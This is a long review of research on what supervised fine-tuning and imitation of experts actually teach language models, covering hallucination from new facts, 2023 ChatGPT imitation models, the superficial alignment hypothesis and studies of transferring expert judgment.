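When a language model writes a word, it takes an action that affects what it writes next. Once the wrist model has written "fracture", it will most likely continue with what follows a real diagnosis of fracture, such as a cast and an appointment in two weeks. These later sentences agree with the diagnosis and make it more convincing, although the model has no new information about the wrist.

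Ortega and colleagues demonstrated the effect with a simulated gambling machine that had five levers. The best lever paid out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The simulated expert pulled the best lever 60% of the time. An imitator that treated its own past pulls as if the expert had made them settled on a bad lever in two of three runs, in one case pulling it 19 times out of 20. With this error corrected, all three runs ended mostly on the best lever. Three runs illustrate the mechanism but are too few to show how often it occurs.

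The same authors limit their argument by noting that the error is small when the model's input reveals most of what the expert knew. A lawyer who comments on a contract works largely from the contract, and a user can give a model the whole document. A doctor at a bedside also sees how the patient looks and moves. Some of those observations go into the notes, but Polanyi's account of tacit knowledge implies that others cannot. The hidden-information argument is therefore stronger for bedside medicine than for contract review, and it weakens as users supply more of the case.

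Ortega and colleagues argue that recordings of experts, however many there are, cannot in general cure self-delusion. They propose letting the model act and having the expert show what the right action would have been at that point. A related method, on-policy distillation, trains a model on its own attempts with feedback from a stronger teacher. In *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026) make a theoretical case for this method when the expert's feedback is noisy.

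### Fine-tuning and invented facts

Facts that an expert knows and a model doesn't are also hidden information. In *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Goldberg (2023) presents an argument he credits to John Schulman of OpenAI. Copying the answer in a training example teaches a model to use what it knows if it already knows the answer, but otherwise can only teach it to memorise that one answer or, worse, to produce confident answers without knowing them. Fluent false statements of this kind are called hallucinations. The developer usually cannot tell which answers the model already knows.

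Goldberg applied the argument to imitation models. A small model trained on ChatGPT's answers does not encode the same facts as ChatGPT, so it learns to give answers when it lacks the facts, and perhaps to output "I don't know" when it has them. Readers replied that supervised fine-tuning had reduced hallucination on average in OpenAI's earlier results, which left the argument in need of a controlled test.

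In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) asked PaLM 2-S, a Google base model, factual questions and classed a fact as unknown if the model never answered correctly in about 170 attempts. They then fine-tuned copies of the model on equal-sized datasets with different shares of unknown facts, and tested them on other questions.

The models learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. When the researchers stopped training early, most of the unknown facts had not sunk in, and they did almost no harm. When training continued until the model had memorised everything, accuracy fell. A simple formula fitted the results well:

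> accuracy (%) = 36.9 + 7.3 × K − 8.3 × U

K is the share of the training set made up of known facts that the model has learned to reproduce, and U is the corresponding share for unknown facts. If half the examples are unknown and the model has learned only the known half, the formula predicts an accuracy of about 40.6%. If the model has learned both halves, it predicts 36.4%, slightly below the starting value.

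Learning new facts, even true ones, made the model worse at recalling others. The effect was largest when the model was trained to completion on unknown facts alone. It then correctly answered only 56% of the test questions that the base model had consistently got right, compared with 96% when training stopped early.

In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) examine how such a model behaves when it lacks an answer. They propose that a model lowers its loss on unfamiliar examples by learning a "blind guess", meaning the typical answer to questions of that sort, and falls back on it whenever a new question is unfamiliar. To test this, they fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice questions in which the unfamiliar ones always had B or C as the answer. On familiar test questions, the model favoured the correct letter. As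 the questions became less familiar, its answers drifted towards an even split between B and C.

If a model's guesses follow its unfamiliar training examples, changing those examples should change the guesses. Kang and colleagues relabelled the unfamiliar training questions "I don't know", and the model then gave that reply more often as test questions became less familiar. When they put the same number of "I don't know" labels on questions chosen regardless of familiarity, the model gave that reply as readily to familiar questions as to unfamiliar ones.

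This result partly supports the view and partly counts against it. Expert answers copied unchanged reflect the limits of the expert's knowledge, not the model's. But admitting ignorance is part of judgment, and plain imitation taught the model a simple form of it because the researchers measured what the model knew and then rewrote the examples to match.

They also trained models with rewards. A correct answer earned 2 points and a wrong one lost 3. When "I don't know" also lost 3 points, models guessed, and when it lost none, they learned to abstain on unfamiliar questions. If abstaining lost no points, the wrist model, which is right 58% of the time, would average 0.58 × 2 − 0.42 × 3 = −0.1 points per patient by always answering, slightly worse than if it always abstained. So rewards can discourage bluffing, but only if a wrong answer scores lower than "I don't know".

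Learned bluffing may not fully explain what Gekhman and colleagues saw. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes another 2025 finding that after a model learns new facts, the names in those facts become more likely answers even in unrelated contexts. That would be interference between memories, a different fault from copying an expert's confidence. The two faults affect users similarly, but relabelling examples "I don't know" would directly address only the bluffing.

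### The imitation models of 2023

The best-known evidence for the style-only view comes from models trained to imitate ChatGPT. In early 2023 several groups fine-tuned small open models on ChatGPT's answers, and some announced that their models nearly matched it. The developers of one such model, Vicuna, claimed 90% of ChatGPT's quality, which, if true, would mean that competence was easy to copy.

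Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues tested the claim in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary Language Models* (2024), having released a first version in May 2023, six months after ChatGPT came out. They trained the base models GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) and Meta's LLaMA (7 and 13 billion) on between 0.3 million and 150 million tokens of imitation data. The data came from conversations that users had shared online, a published collection of ChatGPT's answers, and public chat channels.

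About 70 crowd workers compared the imitation models with ChatGPT on 255 new prompts, without knowing which model wrote each answer. They rated about 70% of the best imitation model's outputs as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. Because this figure includes ties, it doesn't show that the workers preferred the imitation. The researchers had removed prompts about programming because crowd workers could not review them reliably.

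However, training on broad imitation data left scores flat or lowered them on four tests with known answers, and adding more of this data did not help. The tests covered academic subjects, factual questions, programming and school mathematics. On the factual test, Natural Questions, the 13-billion-parameter model's score fell from 20% to 15%, while ChatGPT scored 31%.

Meanwhile, the copies' style became more like ChatGPT's. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the original LLaMA also did so 13% of the time and the best-trained copy 81%. A second answer from ChatGPT also used a list 83% of the time, so the copy matched ChatGPT's use of lists almost as often as ChatGPT did. GPT-4 judged the tone of the answers, and the share it rated as authoritative rose from 57% to 99% after training on 20 million tokens, the smallest amount in that comparison.

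One pair of answers shows the difficulty the crowd workers faced. The question was how actor-critic methods improve on REINFORCE. Both train a program through rewards. REINFORCE adjusts the program according to the rewards it receives, and actor-critic methods add a component called a critic, which makes learning steadier by estimating how good a situation is. ChatGPT's explanation was mostly correct.

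The imitation model's answer had the same structure as ChatGPT's, with an overview, a numbered list of differences and a closing paragraph that began with "Overall". It stated that standard REINFORCE uses a separate critic for each action, when standard REINFORCE has no critic. Gudibande and colleagues judged the answer completely inaccurate, but a reader who didn't already know the subject would have had no reason to prefer ChatGPT's.

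The study's own results limit the style-only view, because imitation improved accuracy when the researchers chose the training data for one task. They had ChatGPT write about 6,000 question-and-answer examples modeled on Natural Questions and trained on those alone.

| Training data | LLaMA 7B, accuracy on Natural Questions | LLaMA 13B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17% | 20% |
| Broad collection of ChatGPT's answers | 10% | 15% |
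| ChatGPT's examples of the same kind of question | 22% | 27% |

The targeted data closed 7 points of the 11-point gap between the larger model and ChatGPT. With so few examples, the data is unlikely to have contained the answers to most of the test questions, so much of the gain probably came from better use of facts that LLaMA had already absorbed. People who think training brings out existing competence would predict this result.

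Larger base models also did better, both with raters and on the tests. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that most of a model's competence comes from pre-training, which uses on the order of a thousand times more text than their imitation data. They recommended that developers who want better models improve that stage. The imitation models also picked up some of ChatGPT's caution and produced less toxic text. The researchers classed this as style, though knowing when to decline a request also takes judgment.

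The researchers listed several possible flaws. ChatGPT might have seen some of the test questions in training, which would make the gap look wider than it was. They tried only simple ways of collecting imitation data and used only supervised fine-tuning, though they could also have used ChatGPT to generate preference data for a later round of training. The study shows how training on tens of millions of tokens of general conversation affected weak models in 2023, but it doesn't establish a limit on imitation.

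### What later work has changed

Later studies have replaced the broad claim that imitation teaches only style with narrower claims about what is missing and why. The work on token weights shows that developers can recover some content by changing how much each token counts in training, but the result depends heavily on which tokens they favor. One method gives more weight to tokens to which the model already assigns high probability. In Heimann and Jacob's legal test, this method left the model's answers slightly worse than they were without training. *PG-SFT* (2026) offers a likely reason from its work on agents, where the method usually gives the strongest supervision to dispensable words and fixed parts of the format.

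Weighting helps only if a person or program marks the decisive words in advance. Heimann and Jacob found that a language model could do most of this marking for legal answers, where an answer looks nothing like a citation, but could not do it where a wrong guess would also look plausible. In matters of professional judgment, wrong guesses often do look plausible. Judgment can also show in an omission, such as a test that a doctor decides not to order, which leaves no token to mark.

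Studies of models' internals give the style-only view weak support. Zhao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, compared base models with their fine-tuned versions and found that the changes were concentrated in the last layers, which are closest to the choice of words and where one might expect a change of style. But when they trained only the middle layers, one model solved 37.5% of a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 28% under a standard method. Fine-tuning can evidently affect more than wording, and developers have some control over how much.

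*Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) gives a clear recent example of copying without competence. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 does better on some arithmetic problems if it first writes meaningless filler, such as the numbers from 1 to 100 or a row of dots, because it does useful computation internally while writing it. The researchers trained another model, Qwen3-235B, to reproduce the filler and then the answer. It learned to write the filler but not to do the computation that made the filler useful. Its arithmetic improved with the training, but it did equally well when it left the filler out.

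Filler is an extreme case because it contains no information about the problem. Most expert writing contains some, and an expert who explains why one drug is safe and another is not has written down part of the reasoning behind the decision. The argument from hidden information applies to what experts leave out, so it is weaker when they write down more of their reasoning.

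## The view that training brings out competence the model already had

The imitation models that improved on factual questions probably did so by making better use of facts that LLaMA already had. If most later training works this way, it mainly selects among the ways of writing the model already has, and any competence that appears with the selected one was there before.

### The superficial alignment hypothesis

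The best-known version of this view is the superficial alignment hypothesis, which Zhou, Liu and colleagues put forward in *LIMA* (2023). It holds that a model's "knowledge and capabilities are learnt almost entirely during pretraining", and that alignment, their word for the training that turns a base model into an assistant, teaches the model which formats to use with people. A base model might continue a question about simvastatin as a forum thread, a patient leaflet or a pharmacist's note, and training it on pharmacists' notes makes that format the default.

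If later training only brings out competence the model already had, a small number of examples should be enough. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA on 1,000 examples. They took 750 from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and a Reddit forum for short fiction, wrote 200 themselves, and drew 50 from an existing collection of language tasks. On 300 new prompts, crowd workers rated the resulting model's answers as equal to or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases. They also usually preferred the model, called LIMA, to one trained from the same base on 52,000 examples.

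Crowd workers have rated imitation models highly even when the facts were wrong, so such ratings are weak evidence of competence. Zhou and colleagues graded 50 of LIMA's answers themselves and found that 44 met the prompt's requirements. This is better evidence, but the sample is small.

LIMA's training set included 13 requests that the model should partly or wholly refuse. On 30 sensitive test prompts, the model responded safely to 80%, but it was more likely to give an unsafe answer when the harmful intent was only implied. A few examples seem to have been enough for it to refuse obviously harmful requests, but less so for the judgment needed to recognise implied harm.

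Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, compared a tuned model with its base model token by token. They had the tuned model write an answer. At each position, they gave the base model the question and the answer so far, and checked how highly it ranked the token the tuned model had chosen. Across 1,000 examples, 77.7% of the tokens were also the base model's first choice, and 92.2% were among its top three. The rest were mostly words such as "However", "Here" and "cannot". The base model would have chosen most of the tokens that carried facts anyway.

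Lin and colleagues then prompted the base models with only instructions and three examples, without tuning them. On their tests, Mistral 7B and Llama 2 70B did as well as the tuned versions or better.

The token counts are less decisive than they look, partly because the base model predicts each token after seeing the tuned model's answer up to that point, so its predictions depend on what the tuned model has already written. A small share of tokens can also contain a large share of the decisions. In the earlier example of a pharmacist's 100-token answer, four tokens stated the decision, and all four could be among the roughly eight that fall outside the base model's top three. Lin and colleagues count "cannot" as style, although a pharmacist who writes it has usually decided something.

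Jain, Kirk and Lubana (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, reached a similar conclusion by examining the model's internals. In their experiments, fine-tuning rarely altered the underlying capabilities and usually added a thin "wrapper" on top of them. Abilities that seemed lost returned after a little further training on a related task.

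### Expert examples as a selector

A single example can make a large difference without teaching a new skill. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, point out that "4", "a simple addition problem" and "2 × 2" are all correct responses to "What is 2 + 2?". If a learner can already add, one example can settle which kind of answer it should give. In their idealised version, a learner that finds m rules equally likely has log₂ m bits of uncertainty, or three bits for eight rules, and an example that fits only one rule removes all of it.

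Suppose a developer fine-tunes a base model on 1,000 answers by pharmacists, none of which mentions simvastatin. The model's pre-training data included hundreds of documents about the simvastatin interaction, but nothing about a second interaction, which only one obscure report describes. Fine-tuning makes the model answer every question in a pharmacist's manner, but adds no competence beyond what it gained in pre-training. Its answer about simvastatin is likely to be right, because the examples have drawn out something it already knew, while its answer about the second interaction is a guess in the same firm tone.

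The style-only view predicts that the second answer will be equally confident, but it explains an improvement in the first answer less easily. The selector view also predicts that the same examples will help a better base model more, as Gudibande and colleagues found with larger models. On this view, a role prompt might make the same selection without any training.

Adopting a professional register sometimes seems to improve a model's answers. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) describes a base model that tended to give direct and sometimes inaccurate answers. After an adjustment that mostly affected style, it organised its answers in steps and was right more consistently. In one case, opening with "To find" made a marked difference, since a text that begins that way tends to continue with a method. Writing out the steps of a calculation is part of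 an expert's register and also helps to get the answer right.

Post-training can improve or worsen a model's use of information it already represents. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, asked six open base models and their tuned versions whether German texts were written by a person or an AI. A linear probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's internal activity, separated the two kinds of text well, but the models' own answers did not and often ranked the texts the wrong way round. Post-training made this worse on average. It helped with true and false statements that contained a negation. Probes could tell which of these were true almost perfectly in every model, yet several base models answered badly until post-training corrected their answers.

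Saying that a model already had a competence can mean either that the information is somewhere in the network or that the model can use it in an answer. Only the second is competence in the sense that matters to a patient. Laubrock found that adding only 2,000 correctly labelled news texts to the training data improved a model's answers on newspaper and textbook passages but reversed them on chat messages.

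### The length of the shortest program

The superficial alignment hypothesis relied on words such as "knowledge" and "capabilities", which were vague enough that its supporters and critics could argue about different things. In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) instead consider how long a computer program has to be to reach a given score on a task, and how much shorter it can be with access to the model.

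| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| T | A task: its questions, how often each comes up, and a rule for scoring answers | School mathematics problems, scored right or wrong |
| δ | The target score | 90% correct |
| P, len(P) | A program, and its length in bits | A Python script with any data it needs |
| θ | The model's stored parameters | The weights of a pre-trained model |

The complexity of a task is the length of the shortest program that reaches the target performance. The information the model contains about the task is how much shorter that program becomes when it can use the model.

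> C(T_δ) = min { len(P) : score of P ≥ δ }
>
> C(T_δ | θ) = min { len(P) : score of P with access to θ ≥ δ }
>
> I(T_δ ; θ) = C(T_δ) − C(T_δ | θ)

If the shortest program that reaches a given score on a task took 10 megabytes without the model and 1 megabyte with it, the model would contain 9 megabytes of information about the task at that score. In these terms, the hypothesis is that many useful tasks require a long program without the model (a large C(T_δ)) but only a short one with it (a small C(T_δ | θ)).

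No general method can find the shortest program, so Vergara-Browne and colleagues wrote many programs and recorded their lengths and scores. Each length is an upper limit on the shortest length needed for that score, because a shorter program may exist. Some programs put a few examples into the prompt, some contained examples and fine-tuned the model on them, and some contained a small set of extra weights. The lengths did not include standard Python libraries.

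The programs used the model itself to compress their stored examples. The number of bits each token takes up is the training loss from the previous section, expressed in different units. Expert text that the model already predicts well therefore adds almost nothing to a program's length, while text it predicts poorly adds a lot.

The models were SmolLM3 3B, Olmo3 7B and Olmo3 32B, taken from the end of their first stage of pre-training. The tasks were school mathematics (GSM8K), translation from English to French, and following instructions about the form of an answer. In mathematics, the three models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% without adaptation. A program of about 545 bytes raised Olmo3 32B to 72.2%, and one of 151 kilobytes, the size of an ordinary image, raised it to 78.4%. In translation, a program of about 500 bytes raised Olmo3 7B from 22.6 to 34.4 on BLEU, a measure of overlap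 with a reference translation. The best scores on instruction following took a larger program, about 1.25 megabytes, but the pre-training text for these models ran to tens of terabytes.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues also compared stages of training. In mathematics, Olmo3 7B reached at most 1.1% with random weights and 67.6% with pre-trained weights, though reaching 67.6% took a long program. After post-training, programs longer than about 10,000 bits made little further difference, so post-training had made most of the available performance easy to reach. Some of that may be because the developers had included training data for the mathematics and instruction tests in post-training.

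### Critics and the reply

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, took the hypothesis to imply that a few examples should bring a model close to its best score. They fine-tuned Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral models on growing amounts of data for mathematics, programming, instruction following and questions that need several steps. Scores kept rising, roughly as a power law:

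> P ∝ D^(1/b)

Here P is the score, D is the number of examples and b is a constant fitted to each model and task. If b were 4, a developer would need 16 times as many examples to double the score.

They also sorted the wrong answers of Llama 3 models by type, with GPT-4o as the judge. In mathematics and multi-step questions, formatting errors had mostly levelled off after 100 training examples, while reasoning errors kept falling. That fits the hypothesis as it applies to style but counts against it as it applies to competence. In a further comparison, they trained Llama 3 8B on 1,000 examples of either LIMA's general answers or worked mathematics problems.

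| Training examples | Correct answers in school mathematics | Comparisons won, with GPT-4o as judge |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 general assistant answers (LIMA) | 14.7% | 84.4% |
| 1,000 worked mathematics problems | 46.5% | 0.24% |

The judge strongly preferred the model that was usually wrong, which undermines LIMA's original evidence because that evidence also rested on preferences. But training on 1,000 examples of the right kind roughly tripled the number of correct answers, which is hard to explain unless the base model could already do much of the mathematics.

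Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, accepts that post-training draws out what a base model has, and compares it to a Formula 1 team that spends a season getting more speed from the same chassis. The Allen Institute for AI raised the average score of its small model OLMoE Instruct from 35 to 48 by changing little except post-training. But Lambert calls the superficial alignment hypothesis wrong, because base models can learn from rewards to write long chains of reasoning, which goes well beyond style and raises their scores across many tests. Post-training took only about 5% of the computing for DeepSeek's R1, but the share has grown since. Lambert expects the idea of drawing out existing ability to hold only for lighter post-training, such as specialising a finished model.

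Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply that the hypothesis does not require scores to level off early. Their definition includes the target δ, so a model can reach 78% with very little added information and still need a great deal more to reach 95%. In their tests, even much longer programs hardly improved on 78.4%. For SmolLM3, the best mathematics score required a program of about 6.2 gigabytes, roughly the size of the model, though a shorter one may exist.

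The new definition answers the objection about levelling off, but it makes the hypothesis a matter of degree. Vergara-Browne and colleagues see no principled way to say how short the program or how high the score must be before adaptation counts as superficial. The critics' rising curves are compatible with the hypothesis under this definition. For a professional, the upper end of the curve matters most. A pharmacist who is right about 78% of drug interactions is not competent, and the last 20 points may be where more training is needed.

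### Drawing out an ability or adding one

A rise in a test score does not show whether training drew out an ability the model already had or created a new one. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, separate the two by asking what the model could already produce within a realistic number of attempts. Training is elicitation if it makes those answers more common, and creation if it lets the model produce new answers within a realistic number of attempts.

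They show how far elicitation alone can go. When a developer trains a model with rewards but keeps it close to the original, the ideal result is

> q(y) ∝ p₀(y) × exp(R(y) / β)

where p₀(y) is the original probability of answer y, q(y) is the new one, R(y) is the reward, and β sets how strongly training holds the model to its starting point. Suppose a base model gives the safe reply about simvastatin 1% of the time and the unsafe one 99%. If the safe reply earns a reward that is higher by 6β, its odds rise by a factor of e⁶, or about 400. They go from 1 to 99 to about 4 to 1, and the model now gives the safe reply 80% of the time.

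By Li and Liu's test, that large improvement created no new competence, because the original model would have given the safe reply at least once in a few hundred attempts. But even a model that knows no pharmacology can reach either answer to a two-option question by chance. The distinction between creating competence and bringing it out is more useful for long answers, where a model is very unlikely to produce a correct chain of steps by luck.

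Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, tested this view on mathematical reasoning. They studied nine pairs of models, each with a base model and a version trained to reason at length. They tried to make each base model reason like its trained version by nudging its internal activity towards steps such as checking a result, using the trained version to determine when to nudge and towards which step. This recovered about 76% of the improvement on average for four models trained with rewards, but only 11% for four models trained by supervised fine-tuning on a stronger model's reasoning.

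Venhoff and colleagues conclude that training with rewards mostly taught models when to use reasoning steps they already had, while imitation added new ones. The conclusion about imitation is less secure, because their method may have failed to find the right nudges. If it is correct, it goes against both the style-only view and the superficial alignment hypothesis, since copying a teacher's worked reasoning would have changed more than style.

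The first conclusion supports the hypothesis less than the 76% suggests. The base models could check a result or go back a step, but the trained models determined when to do so, and knowing when to check is much closer to judgment than knowing how.

### Short programs and professional judgment

A short program is evidence that a model already had an ability only if the task would require a longer program without the model. This follows from the definition of I(T_δ ; θ) as the difference between these two lengths. Vergara-Browne and colleagues could estimate only the length with the model, so they did not measure how much information any model contains about a task.

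If 90% of the cases in a hypothetical medical test call for referral to a specialist, a program that always prints "refer" scores 90%. The program is a few bytes long and doesn't need a model. Giving it access to a model would leave it just as short, so its length wouldn't show what the model knows about medicine.

School mathematics is probably not that easy, given how badly the model with random weights did. The instruction-following test is weaker evidence, because the same random model could reach 26.6%. In that test, a model might be told, for example, to explain a concept in lower case or without commas, and it is scored only on the lower case or the commas, so a wrong explanation scores as well as a right one. BLEU measures how closely a translation's wording matches a reference. Of the three tasks, only mathematics was scored on whether the answer was correct, and none of them involved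 a client, a patient or a decision to refuse.

Average scores also hide failures in rare cases. Donoway and colleagues show that learning a rule raises the average score by the rule's benefit in the cases where it applies, multiplied by the share of cases they make up. The gain is therefore small when those cases are rare. Suppose 20 of 1,000 patients who write to a pharmacy need to see a doctor urgently. A model that answers 960 of the other 980 correctly and misses all 20 scores 96%. A very short program could achieve this score without the most important judgment, which is recognizing the patients who need urgent care.

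A fairer test would score only the cases that require judgment and compare the shortest known programs with and without the model. It would need a scoring rule, which is hard to write when competent pharmacists disagree about when to restart a statin. It would also have to separate format from substance. Donoway and colleagues warn that models learn format early in training, which can obscure how fast they learn the task. They suggest scoring only the tokens that state the answer.

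Even a good result on such a test would not explain where the judgment came from. If a base model has any judgment, it learned it by predicting text, and much of the relevant text came from experts describing their cases and decisions.

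## The view that experts' words can carry their judgment

What an expert writes depends on the case. If a pharmacist tells patients on simvastatin to stop taking it and patients on rosuvastatin to continue, someone who reads enough of those replies alongside the questions can work out the rule, even if the pharmacist never states it. On this view, a model that learns from enough experts' words can pick up their judgment in the same way, perhaps including some of the tacit knowledge that they cannot state.

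### How transcripts could reveal unstated know-how

Suppose a pharmacist refers patients with muscle pain to a doctor if they also mention dark urine, but can only explain the decision as a matter of experience. Dark urine comes up in 20 of 200 conversations about muscle pain, and the pharmacist refers all 20 of those patients and nine (5%) of the other 180. Anyone who sorts the conversations by what the patient mentioned will find the rule.

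The number of conversations matters. If one in ten mentions dark urine, a set of three has a 73% chance of containing no mention of it, while a set of 50 has less than a 1% chance. But if a warning sign appears in only one conversation in 1,000, even a set of 320 has a 73% chance of missing it. The argument is therefore much stronger for common decisions than for the rare ones that may matter most.

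The view also depends on the transcript including whatever the expert was responding to. Otherwise, the hidden-information problem returns. Even with a complete transcript, a model may learn a pattern in the replies that wasn't the expert's reason for them. If most of the patients who mentioned dark urine were elderly, for example, a model might learn to refer people based on their age.

### Tutors' replies to mistakes

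*Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (Cho, Funk and colleagues, 2026) tests the argument on mathematics tutoring. It uses 700 real tutoring conversations with children in the first to fifth grades, which Wang and colleagues published in 2024. Each includes a pupil's mistake, a novice tutor's reply, and the reply an expert teacher would have given. In one, a pupil says that Mike has 10 cookies left after eating three of his four. The novice praises the attempt and awards a point. The expert suggests drawing four cookies and erasing the three that Mike ate.

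Wang and colleagues had also interviewed four expert teachers and turned their accounts into a three-step guide: infer the type of error, choose a strategy, and identify the intention behind it. Cho and colleagues used this guide as the benchmark for what experts can put into words. They then asked GPT-4o to write its own guides to how expert teachers think. It wrote one without any conversations to draw on, another using 320 conversations, and a third using the same 320 but limited to three steps. The model was given the conversations in its prompt and was not trained on them.

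In the first experiment, GPT-4o used each guide to reply to mistakes in 122 other conversations. In the second, people who had never tutored mathematics read one guide or none, and each replied to five mistakes. GPT-4o scored all the replies out of 10 for usefulness and caring, and also scored its own for sounding human.

| Guide | GPT-4o's gain over having no guide | Novices in the group | Novices' remaining gap to experts |
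|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 99 | 0.84 |
| From interviews with experts | 0.47 | 87 | 0.43 |
| By GPT-4o, without conversations | 0.43 | 85 | 0.48 |
| By GPT-4o, from conversations | 0.72 | 91 | −0.09 |
| By GPT-4o, from conversations, in three steps | 0.62 | 94 | 0.46 |

The free-form guide drawn from conversations beat the experts' guide by 0.25 points when GPT-4o used it and by 0.52 when novices did. Novices who read the free-form guide scored about as well as the experts, give or take 0.7 points. Limiting the guide to three steps removed the whole advantage for novices.

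Most of the advantage was in how the replies addressed the pupil. The guide from conversations raised novices' scores for caring by 0.82 points compared with the experts' guide, but made no statistically significant difference to usefulness. GPT-4o's own replies gained 0.45 points for caring, 0.12 for sounding human and 0.17 for usefulness, though the gain in usefulness could be due to chance.

The guide's second step, which is to begin by acknowledging the pupil's effort, probably explains much of this. About 60% of the novices' replies in that group opened with something like "Great job" or "Good try", compared with about 40% for the guide that GPT-4o wrote without conversations. The experts' guide lists encouragement as only one of many options.

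A novice who learns to open with praise has learned part of a teacher's register, and perhaps moved a little towards interactional expertise. But a teacher's manner is also part of the skill of teaching, because a discouraged child may stop trying. The study included no pupils, so it did not test whether the praise improved learning.

Cho and colleagues ran two checks on whether GPT-4o was only copying style. In one, they varied the number of conversations it could read. With one to three conversations, its replies scored above the novices' but near or below the experts'. With more, its scores rose above the experts' and levelled off. The researchers take this as evidence that the model was learning how teachers decide, but it might also need more than three examples to learn a style.

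In the other, more informative check, the researchers gave GPT-4o two sets of tips for tutoring writing, and then the same tips with mathematical terms in place of the writing terms. Replies based on the original tips scored 0.59 and 0.26 points below those based on the conversations. The new vocabulary narrowed these gaps only a little, to 0.39 and 0.21 points.

General tips on correcting students did about as well overall as the guide drawn from conversations, and one set of tips did better on caring. But the guide beat the tips on usefulness, by 0.40 and 0.60 points. The transcripts evidently conveyed something about teaching mathematics that general advice lacked, though they weren't shown to convey more than the experts had explained in interviews.

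GPT-4o gave all of these scores. Eight experienced tutors also rated 40 of the replies, and the rank correlation between their ratings and GPT-4o's was 0.71, where 1 is perfect agreement. The correlation was 0.79 for caring but only 0.54 for usefulness, the criterion closest to competence. GPT-4o's own replies, written without any guide, scored within 0.05 points of the expert teachers' replies. Either GPT-4o already replied as well as the teachers did, or the scale doesn't measure much of what makes them experts.

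The main results held when Grok 4 Fast did the scoring, and largely held when Claude Haiku 4.5 or Sonnet 4.5 wrote the guides and replies and did the scoring. Claude 3 Haiku, an older and weaker model, gained nothing from the conversations. A model apparently needs some competence to benefit from them.

### Matching individual experts

Cho and colleagues looked for what many teachers had in common, whereas Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, tried to match individual experts on a task with no agreed answers. Nine experts, three from language-processing research and six from the IT industry, had scored patent-based business ideas on qualities such as technical validity, market size and innovativeness. The researchers gave Llama 3.1 8B a few of each expert's scores and tested how often its scores for other ideas exactly matched that expert's.

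They compared prompting, fine-tuning and model editing, which inserts information by directly changing selected parameters. Developers normally use editing to correct facts, but here they used it to insert the expert's professional background and a few scored examples.

| Method | Average match across nine experts | Lowest and highest |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt without examples | 16% | 2% and 34% |
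| Prompt with a few examples | 27% | 11% and 44% |
| Fine-tuning | 33% | 22% and 46% |
| Model editing | 29% | 20% and 39% |

Editing did best for five of the experts, mostly by small margins. Where fine-tuning did better, the margin could be large, at 26 points for one expert. Before it was given any of the experts' scores, the model also matched some of them much more closely than others.

Each expert had filled in a questionnaire about their criteria and explained their scores for some sample proposals. Adding the stated criteria to the edit lowered accuracy for seven of the nine experts, and by an average of 3 points across all nine. Adding the explanations as well left accuracy 5 points lower than with background alone. This is some evidence against the view that experts' words carry their judgment, since the model imitated the experts less accurately when the edit included more of their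 words.

Lin, Hirota and colleagues suggest that the scores rested partly on tacit knowledge. They also note that the experts answered the questionnaire after scoring, so their explanations may be rationalisations. The tutoring study likewise found that experts' actions were a better guide than their explanations, though in that study having the explanations was still better than having none.

The experts were not consistent with themselves either. When they rescored some proposals about three months later, only 37.5% of the scores were the same. Even a perfect copy of their first scores would have matched their second scores only that often, so an average match of 33% is not as poor as it looks. But every score the experts changed moved by a single point, while the edited model was off by two or more points in 42% of cases, so the experts' inconsistency cannot explain errors of that size.

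Accuracy under editing averaged between 33% and 36% for technical validity, market size and specificity, and below 10% for competitive advantage, innovativeness and whether the product met a real need. Lin, Hirota and colleagues explain the higher averages by saying that a proposal's text contains most of what someone needs to judge those qualities. This explanation does not fit market size well, because they also list it among the qualities that often require outside knowledge.

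The study used one small model and few examples per expert, and those examples were mainly scores rather than sentences. It provides some evidence that a handful of decisions doesn't convey an expert's judgment, but weaker evidence that thousands of explained decisions wouldn't.

### Critiques of a learner's own mistakes

A transcript shows what an expert did, which may be little help to a learner who has made a mistake the expert never would. A critique starts from the learner's mistake and explains it. In *Beyond Corrected Actions*, Zeng, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested critiques on agents, which are models that carry out tasks over many steps, such as the study's tasks of serving airline and retail customers and shopping on a simulated website.

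A learner model attempted each task. A critic, Gemma 4 31B, then checked every step, explained each mistake and wrote the action the learner should have taken. The critic was a model, so the study is about expert feedback, but not from human experts. The researchers trained four learners on different parts of this feedback. The figures below are averages over the four learners and both kinds of task.

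| What the learner trained on where it had made a mistake | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Nothing (before training) | 42.8% |
| Corrected action, with the mistake removed | 51.2% |
| Corrected action, with the mistake left in view | 52.5% |
| Critique only | 57.4% |
| Critique and corrected action | 59.5% |

Models trained on both critiques and corrected actions scored 8.4 points higher than models trained on corrected actions alone. Models trained only on critiques also beat those trained only on corrected actions, even though they never trained on the right action for the steps they had got wrong. The models had no critic during the tests, so the explanations had changed what they did and not just how they wrote, as the view predicts.

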